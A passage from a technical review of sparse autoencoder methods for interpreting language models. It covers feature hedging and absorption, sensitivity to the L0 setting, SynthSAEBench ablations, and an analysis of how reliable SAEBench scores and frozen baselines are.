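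With 3,072 features, TopK came out ahead when firing rates were most unequal, because the imbalance damaged ReLU's dictionary much more. A standard SAE applies the same penalty to every activation, but a rare feature contributes to few inputs and gets little of the training signal. Rare features have the same disadvantage in TopK, so this does not fully explain why the damage to ReLU's dictionary was so much greater.

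TopK also did best in the 100-feature test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, but the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs in that test had a very weak sparsity penalty. The result therefore does not show that TopK would beat them at the same L0, which is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their SAEs.

Researchers usually can't calculate these recovery scores on a real model. Xiangchen Song and colleagues propose a substitute in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025). They train the same SAE with different random seeds, match the latents of two runs one to one, and measure how similar the matched directions are. On data with planted features, this agreement tracked recovery of the true features. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations reached an agreement of 0.80.

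Two runs could still agree on the same wrong directions. In the example of the parent and its four missing children, every run that minimises the squared error with the same codes would learn the same blend, so the runs would agree perfectly even though the blend has a cosine of only 0.89 with the parent. The true features are known in SynthSAEBench, so comparing the five seeds of each SAE type would show how often this happens.

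## How correlation, hierarchy and a wrong sparsity setting change the order

An SAE that blends a parent feature with its missing child features reconstructs its inputs better than one that learns the parent's correct direction, so longer training won't remove the blend. Researchers have varied one property at a time in data with planted features to see which wrong directions each property causes SAEs to learn. Some of these properties also change which SAE variant ranks first.

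### Correlated features and too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use that term for the mixing of correlated features in an SAE with too few latents. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features of strength one and one latent. Feature 1 appears in 25 per cent of inputs. In the hierarchical version, feature 2 appears in 20 per cent of those inputs and in no others.

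Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. But if it encodes and decodes along the same direction, it has a lower average error when that direction leans 13 degrees towards feature 2.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, feature 1 only | Squared error, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both features | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

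The mixed direction contains 0.24 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained learned a direction close to this one, with a cosine to feature 2 about a quarter of its cosine to feature 1.

They then changed how often feature 2 fires with and without feature 1.

| Relation | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is absent | Direction of the latent |
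|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Hierarchical | 20% | never | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The same mixture, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

A strong L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated, because a mixed latent then also fires on inputs that contain only feature 2, which increases the penalty. The hierarchical data contain no such inputs. When the correlation is negative, the latent subtracts feature 2, which never makes it fire more often. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in both correlated cases, even under a weak penalty, so the errors in those cases came from having too few latents.

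Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language-model SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the part of their directions that the new latents cover. On Gemma-2-2b, this happened much more in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still happened at 65,536. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, as the example with positive correlation would suggest.

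SynthSAEBench provides only a weak test of correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied its correlation scale s from 0 to 0.25, with every SAE at an L0 of 25. As s increased, F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. Explained variance rose for every SAE type except Matryoshka, an exception they attribute to dead latents. Matryoshka SAEs still had the highest MCC and F1.

The effect may be small because the correlations were small. Normally distributed numbers determine which features fire, and the correlation between two of them is typically about s²√r, where r is the rank of the correlation matrix. At the default values of s = 0.1 and r = 25, this is 0.05. The benchmark also scales the correlations down when they would make the matrix invalid. With 16,384 features, this happens once s exceeds about 0.12, so the typical correlation never exceeds roughly 0.08, even at s = 0.25.

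Changing the rank from 1 to 100 at s = 0.075 had a negligible effect. The same formula gives a typical correlation between 0.006 and 0.06 in that test, so the result is weak evidence about features that often fire together.

### Parents, children and absorption

When an SAE has enough latents for both a parent feature and its child, sparsity pressure can produce absorption instead of hedging. In the earlier example, the latent for "comma" also included the direction for its parent, "punctuation mark", and the parent's latent stayed off whenever a comma was present.

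Hedging adds some of the child's direction to both the encoder and the decoder of the parent's latent. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder correct but subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, which switches the parent's latent off when the child is present. Absorption also adds the parent's direction to the child's decoder.

Full absorption would lower MCC through the child's latent and F1 through the parent's. Suppose a child feature is present a fifth of the time its parent is, and with equal strength. The parent's latent then has a cosine of 1.00 with its feature, but its recall is only 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent detects its feature perfectly, but its cosine is only 0.71.

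Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs trained on language models.

The nested Matryoshka loss prevented absorption on Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic data, whose features form a known tree, because the first few latents had to reconstruct the input alone. But each short prefix of latents is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging.

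Chanin and colleagues tested this trade-off with one parent and three children. The parent fired on 25 per cent of inputs, and each child fired on 15 per cent of the inputs that contained the parent. They weighted the loss of the inner prefix, which contained only the parent's latent, by β. The parent's latent showed absorption at β = 0, which gives a standard SAE, and hedging at very large β. At β = 0.25, the positive and negative contributions of the children nearly cancelled, and the SAE was close to correct.

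The balance depends on how often the children fire. When Chanin and colleagues gave the children conditional firing rates of 2, 20 and 50 per cent, the best single weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged slightly towards the most frequent one. They started training from the correct dictionary, so the test shows which way the loss pushes an SAE, but not whether training from a random start would find the solution.

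On SynthSAEBench, a deeper hierarchy did not change the order of the methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 128 trees but gave each parent two children instead of four and extended the trees from three levels below the root to six. This put 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees, up from 10,880. Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, and the standard L1 SAE did poorly on every score.

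The benchmark may favor Matryoshka because the first prefix has 128 latents, one for each tree's root. Roots also fire more often than their descendants, so they are natural candidates for that prefix. Changing the number of trees while keeping the prefixes fixed would test how much this match contributes to Matryoshka's lead. The deeper hierarchy does not test this because it has the same number of roots.

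Matching pursuit had the advantage on the smaller planted hierarchy in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, where features were correlated both within and between levels. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data.

### A target L0 that is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE also mixes correlated features when it has enough latents overall but is allowed to use too few on each input. They planted five perpendicular features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another.

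A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents per input across a batch. Its latents for the other four features all picked up some of the first feature. With a correlation of −0.4, they picked up a negative amount, and with no correlation they remained correct. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

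Their proof includes an example that shows this incentive. Feature 1 appears alone in 40 per cent of inputs and with feature 2 in another 40 per cent, always at strength one, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.40. Turning the first latent 32 degrees towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.15. If the second latent can also change, keeping the first on feature 1 and pointing the second halfway between the features removes the error completely. This solution is absorption, which suggests that an L0 that is too low can produce absorption as well as hedging.

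A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11.

| SAE's L0 | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for frequent features are worst |
| 11 | All latents match true features |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look much worse than the trained SAE's mixed one.

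Too low an L0 early in training can also cause errors that remain after L0 is raised. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Claude's improved Matryoshka SAE also started with a higher L0.

Comparing all variants at the same L0 is therefore fair only if that L0 suits them equally. The right value depends partly on width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the cleanest directions near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. By the same rule, SynthSAEBench's SAEs with 4,096 latents should have an L0 of about 25 instead of the full 34. All five types had a higher MCC at an L0 of 25 than at 20, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU had a lower F1. The L0 that gives the best directions therefore need not give the best detectors.

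Korznikov and colleagues' runs on SynthSAEBench also fit the finding that setting L0 too low damages the dictionary more than setting it too high. All four types recovered more at k = 100 than at k = 20. This kind of mixing could not appear in their own 3,200-feature data, because those features fire independently.

JumpReLU has an advantage when nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the 50-feature data with a method from Anthropic, and a wide range of penalty weights produced an L0 close to 11, so a rough choice of weight was good enough. SynthSAEBench uses the original JumpReLU method with a controller that forces each SAE to a chosen L0, so JumpReLU loses this advantage there.

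*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes using the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents to look for the right L0 when the features are unknown. Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more, which raises the average. On the planted data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

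In another SynthSAEBench ablation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made all features rarer by multiplying every firing probability by the same factor. They scaled the SAEs' L0 by that factor too, to 12.5 at half the normal rates. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best MCC and F1, and matching pursuit SAEs still had the best reconstruction. Because the target L0 changed with the true L0, this tested the effect of sparser data, not a wrong L0 setting.

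### Feature strengths that vary widely

Changing the spread of feature strengths did change which variant had the highest MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's strength the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, while keeping the average strength, before negative values were cut off, between 4 and 5. As the spread grew, MCC rose and F1 fell for every variant. At high spreads, the standard L1 SAE had the highest MCC, although it has the lowest under the benchmark's default settings.

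Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the opposite trends in MCC and F1 by noting that very strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to tell from interference. The scoring rule may add to the fall in F1. At a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths drawn are negative. The benchmark sets these to zero but, by its definition, still counts the features as present. If the code follows that definition, even an SAE with no false activations could reach a recall of only about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.8.

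The authors do not know why the L1 SAE does so well here. Shrinkage may matter less because it removes a smaller share of very strong activations. The L1 penalty might then still discourage latents from mixing positively correlated features, while causing less distortion. Measuring each SAE type's hedging as the spread increases would test this.

### Features that are not single directions

All these tests give each feature one direction. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) consider concepts with other shapes and examine which regions of the space can make a latent fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the k largest, so its region is made of wedges around the origin. It can isolate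 concepts that differ in angle, but a TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every input.

Their first experiment used clusters of points in a plane, each representing one concept. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if the cluster was far from the origin, but not if it was near. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one near the origin. TopK had similar, mediocre scores on both. SpaDE, their own SAE, scored 1 on both. Its latents respond to the distance between the input and a learned point, which suits data made of clusters.

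The second experiment had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each in its own subspace, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE reached that level for nearly every cluster at nearly every setting, because they could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

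These results do not transfer directly to sparse sums of features, because each input belonged to exactly one cluster. In SynthSAEBench, many features are active at once. Linear probes detect that benchmark's features almost perfectly, so flat boundaries do not limit ReLU and JumpReLU there.

A feature that occupies several dimensions can also cause an SAE to learn more latents than it needs. Suppose a feature can point anywhere on a circle of radius 1, as language models seem to represent days of the week. Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point. But for a point halfway between two of them, the activations have an L1 norm of 1.41, and adding a latent that points directly at it would lower this to 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the L1 objective favours such extra latents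 in general. It also proves that splitting a feature in this way is unavoidable if the reconstruction error must be low and fewer latents may fire together than the feature has dimensions.

Splitting of this kind is also hard to score. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SAEs can represent a curved feature through a group of latents whose directions together span it. There is then no single true direction to compare with the group, as a one-to-one matching score such as MCC requires.

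Noise can also cause splitting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example with two equally likely clusters in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite points, with normally distributed noise of variance one in every direction. The ideal SAE has two latents, one pointing to each centre. The paper calculates the best loss such an SAE can achieve, as a reference for detecting over-splitting.

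An L1 SAE with more latents can beat that reference by fitting noise. With λ = 2, the best activation for a latent perpendicular to the line between the centres is the amount by which the noise in its direction exceeds 1. Such a latent fires on 16 per cent of inputs and lowers the average loss by 0.075. There are 99 perpendicular directions with two signs each, so 198 of these latents would lower the loss by about 15, although none of them helps to identify the cluster. A TopK SAE with k above 1 has a similar problem, because each input contains only one cluster and the remaining active latents can only fit noise.

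### Inputs that depend on their neighbours

The planted data sets above draw each input independently, but neighbouring parts of an image often show the same object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that a standard SAE's loss does not account for this, because it sums the losses of separate image patches and would be the same if the patches were shuffled. The independence in their title is between patches, not features.

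Mencattini and colleagues add a penalty that splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble its neighbours', and a local part, which should differ from them. They tested this Spatial-SAE on synthetic data with known dictionaries, using four kinds of SAE. It recovered concepts better than the corresponding standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. The data were generated by combining smooth and local parts in the same way, so the test favours their method. Because the penalty can be added to existing SAEs, the result supports changing the loss rather than choosing one activation function over another.

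### Effects on the order of variants

The rows below range from a single latent to 16,384 features, and in several of them the data were built to match the assumptions of the method that does best.

| Data property or setting | Effect | Favoured variant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated features, too few latents | Latents mix features | L1 for positive correlation, none for negative | Chanin and colleagues, two features |
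| Slightly stronger correlation, or a different rank | Little change | Matryoshka on MCC and F1 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench |
| Parents and children, enough latents | Children absorb parents | Matryoshka | Bussmann and colleagues, planted tree |
| Deeper hierarchy | Order unchanged | Matryoshka on MCC and F1 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench |
| Unknown true L0 | A wrong L0 mixes features, especially if too low | JumpReLU, if free to settle near the true L0 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50 features |
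| Lower firing rates | Order unchanged | Matryoshka on MCC and F1 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench |
| Widely varying strengths | MCC rises, F1 falls | L1 on MCC | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench |
| Concepts without a flat boundary | ReLU and JumpReLU cannot isolate them | SpaDE | Hindupur and colleagues, clusters in a plane |
| Concepts of different dimensions | TopK reconstructs large ones poorly | ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE | Hindupur and colleagues, five clusters |
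| Noisy clusters | Extra latents fit noise | None shown | *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, with the calculation above |
| Neighbouring patches share concepts | Standard SAEs fragment concepts | Any of four types with a spatial penalty | Mencattini and colleagues, 300 settings |

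## How reliable the scores on real language models are

Researchers can check a ranking on data with planted features only against a ranking on real language models, which must itself be reliable. That second ranking usually comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests run on more than 200 SAEs. Three of the tests cover reconstruction, absorption and unlearning (the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model). The other five try to measure whether latents correspond to concepts that people can name.

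### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Sparse probing starts from labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews. It picks the k latents whose average activations differ most between the two groups and trains a linear classifier, or probe, on only those latents. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, so guessing scores 0.5. A newer version called sae-probes uses 113 classification tasks instead of five data sets and tunes each probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation.

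In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, it encodes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

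Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) set latents to zero. SCR trains a probe to recognise a profession on data in which profession and gender always coincide, so the probe can use gender as a shortcut. It then zeroes the N latents most associated with gender and measures accuracy on balanced data:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

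If the biased probe scores 60 per cent, an unbiased probe scores 90 per cent, and zeroing the latents raises the biased probe to 75 per cent, the SCR score is 0.5.

TPP trains one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions, then zeroes the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If accuracy fell by 20 points for the nurse probe and by an average of 5 points for the others, the score would be 0.15.

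Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness" in the post that announced the suite. Karvonen and colleagues were more cautious in the later paper, noting that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range and that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

### Noise from repeating a test

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited these five tests and sae-probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores came from the tests. The SAE has 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

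| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
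| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that a researcher can be 95 per cent confident isn't noise. It equals √2 × 2.78, or 3.93, standard deviations. The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and the 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For TPP at N = 10, the required difference is larger than the score.

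RAVEL's overall score has low noise because its two components, cause and isolation, trade off against each other. Their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001. For the errors to cancel this closely, a run that changed the intended attribute more often must also have disturbed the other attributes more often, by about the same amount.

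### Scores during training and between similar SAEs

Chanin next tested whether scores improve as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2b activations for 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints of each. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's overall score improved.

As training continued, TPP fell for all four SAEs at N = 50 and above. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, even at N = 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. At 0.065 per billion tokens, SCR drops by about 0.09 between 100 million tokens and the end of training, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

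Chanin takes a falling score as a clear sign of a bad test, but the score could also fall because longer training makes the SAE's latents worse at isolating a concept. This could happen because sparsity can push an SAE to split or absorb features, which Karvonen and colleagues offer as reasons why SCR gets worse in wider SAEs. Data from language models can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how good the SAE was at each checkpoint.

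Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds, that differed only in the number of prefix lengths sampled at each training step. He then split the variance of 34 scores into the parts due to variant, seed and checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variance in only seven scores. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents still alive, and the other three were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and RAVEL's overall score.

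For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different variant was best on each of the three seeds. That is fewer than would be expected by chance. If the best of the four variants were random on each seed, all three would differ three times in eight, or for about 13 of the 34 scores.

Chanin also measured how well the scores agreed, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 when they rank them in reverse order. Among scores that rose above their own noise, the average correlation was 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones.

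Noise alone could produce most of that fall. Suppose each of an SAE's scores is the sum of its true quality, which is the same for all its scores, and an independent error. The correlation between two scores is then the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If the errors stay the same size, the spread in true quality between SAEs only has to shrink to a third for the correlation to fall from 0.44 to 0.08.

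Part of the disagreement may also be real. The four variants ranked in the same order on the main reconstruction scores for every seed, and those with fewer prefixes always scored better, but an SAE that reconstructs better does not necessarily have cleaner latents. Both averages are taken over only four SAEs, so they are imprecise.

### The same tests on planted data

To check whether the scores track true recovery, Chanin rebuilt three of the tests on SynthSAEBench. He applied them to 35 SAEs of the recommended width, covering seven values of L0 and the five SAE types from the original benchmark runs. He had to leave out automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real text or a real model.

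Each probing task was to detect whether a given feature, or a combination of two or three features, was active. Chanin included combinations because a human concept may not match a single feature. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" as "capital L or lower-case l". Some combinations used only the 4,096 most frequent features, which he assumed the SAEs would learn, and others mixed these with rarer ones.

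| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of frequent features, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations, k = 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

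Sparse probing did best, though its strongest results come from a setting that the original SAEBench does not use. Karvonen and colleagues report k = 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on k = 1, where scores on the two kinds of combination correlated with MCC at only 0.48 and 0.55. On single-feature tasks at k = 16, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing scores also track F1 less closely than they track MCC, because a probe can set its own threshold and so ignore a latent's weak false activations.

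TPP at N = 10 did not correlate with MCC for features the SAEs were expected to learn. The correlation was 0.42 for rarer features, most of which had no latent of their own, whereas a sound test should have shown the opposite pattern.

SCR was more promising at N = 10, but it failed a simpler check. Chanin built a perfect SAE, whose decoder held the 4,096 most frequent true features and whose encoder returned their exact strengths. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than this one, even though their features were flawed.

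The correlation of 0.65 does not show that SCR is reliable for better SAEs, because it describes only SAEs with an MCC below 0.8. If SCR rises with quality in that range but ranks a perfect SAE below a third of the SAEs tested, it must level off or fall at some MCC above 0.8. Researchers who kept tuning their SAEs to raise SCR would eventually move away from the true features. The perfect SAE's exact rank is uncertain because each seed had only 9 to 12 tasks, each using one pair of features.

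The correlation may be negative at N = 500 because a good SAE stores the unwanted feature in one or a few latents, so zeroing 500 also destroys hundreds of other features, some of which the probe needs. A poor SAE spreads the unwanted feature over many latents, so a large N works better for it. Karvonen and colleagues focus on N = 20, where the correlation was still positive, so their main SCR results avoid the worst of this problem.

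Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the planted features' firing rates or strengths. This range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test had only five trained SAEs. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, 45 per cent of the time.

### SAEs with shuffled or random weights

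In another check, Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents in two ways. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so each latent kept its activations but wrote another latent's direction. In the other he replaced all the weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept L0 the same. The probing scores below use k = 5, and the SCR and TPP scores use N = 10.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
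|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or automated interpretation because these tests use only the activations. Unlike MCC, they therefore cannot measure the accuracy of the learned directions. Probing scores presumably tracked MCC on SynthSAEBench because SAEs with good dictionaries also tended to have good encoders, though this is not always the case.

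Sparse probing scores also span a narrow range. At k = 5, the random SAE scored only 0.11 below the trained SAE, so a gap of 0.05 between two SAEs is nearly half the difference between the random and trained SAEs.

### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score when training may change only part of it. They used activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2b and one layer of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, and trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 32 times as many latents as dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each baseline restricts a different part of the SAE:

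- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random initial directions, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. After every training step, the researchers move any direction that has strayed further back to this limit.

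They drew the random directions either uniformly or from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and reported the better choice for each baseline. For the frozen decoder, the better choice was matching the covariance, which gives the baseline some information about the data. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

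| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma | Probing (k = 1), Gemma | RAVEL, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Probing (k = 1), Llama | RAVEL, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

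Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL but 0.66 on probing.

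The trained SAEs also did better in their significance tests than the word "match" suggests. Across the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing at k = 1 and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons could easily have missed real differences. The interpretation scores came from single runs on 200 latents. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the standard deviation was about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 is about twice the typical difference between two runs.

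RAVEL is almost uninformative on Llama. An edit that never changed anything would have a cause score of zero and perfect isolation, for an average of 0.5, and every SAE in the table scored close to that. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The scores at layer 19 of Gemma, between 0.49 and 0.51, have the same problem.

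Even so, the baselines seriously challenge automated interpretation. Roughly 30 per cent of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7, although their encoder directions were random. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so even a random direction can pick out texts with something in common. A good description of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the feature.

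### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to trained SAEs on RAVEL and on reconstruction, so it matters whether it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it does. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the SAE has practically no chance of representing that feature exactly.

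But a latent does not need to represent a feature exactly to learn something about it. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which makes it

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × learned direction

where the learned direction can be anything perpendicular to the start. Every latent can thus reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that it initially had nothing to do with. The nearest of 73,728 random directions already has a cosine of about 0.10 with any feature, and turning it by 37 degrees raises this to 0.68. For comparison, their TopK SAEs averaged 0.64 on SynthSAEBench at k = 20.

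The baseline therefore shows that an SAE can do well on RAVEL without matching any feature at the recovery threshold of 0.8, but not that it can do so without learning feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on how far the decoder could move. At a limit of 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, but a latent could still turn by 18 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.4 with a feature, four times the chance level. With the decoder frozen, the RAVEL score fell to 0.55.

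They chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that a normal JumpReLU SAE barely changes its decoder early in training. After 5 per cent of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions were still near where they started. They call this lazy training. This explains how a constrained decoder can reconstruct well, but the measurements stop at 10 per cent of training, so they don't show how far the directions move later.

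To help settle the matter, researchers could subtract the starting direction from each soft-frozen latent and compare what remains with a fully trained SAE's latents. They could also train soft-frozen SAEs on planted data and measure how well these recover the planted features. Chanin's SAE with entirely random weights is a stricter baseline, and it scored well below the trained SAE on probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

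### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE found the one correct set of features, training it again from another random start should give the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

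Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B, the share was 30 per cent. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries or a larger k. ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Song and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.80, but that is an average cosine, so it isn't comparable with these shares.

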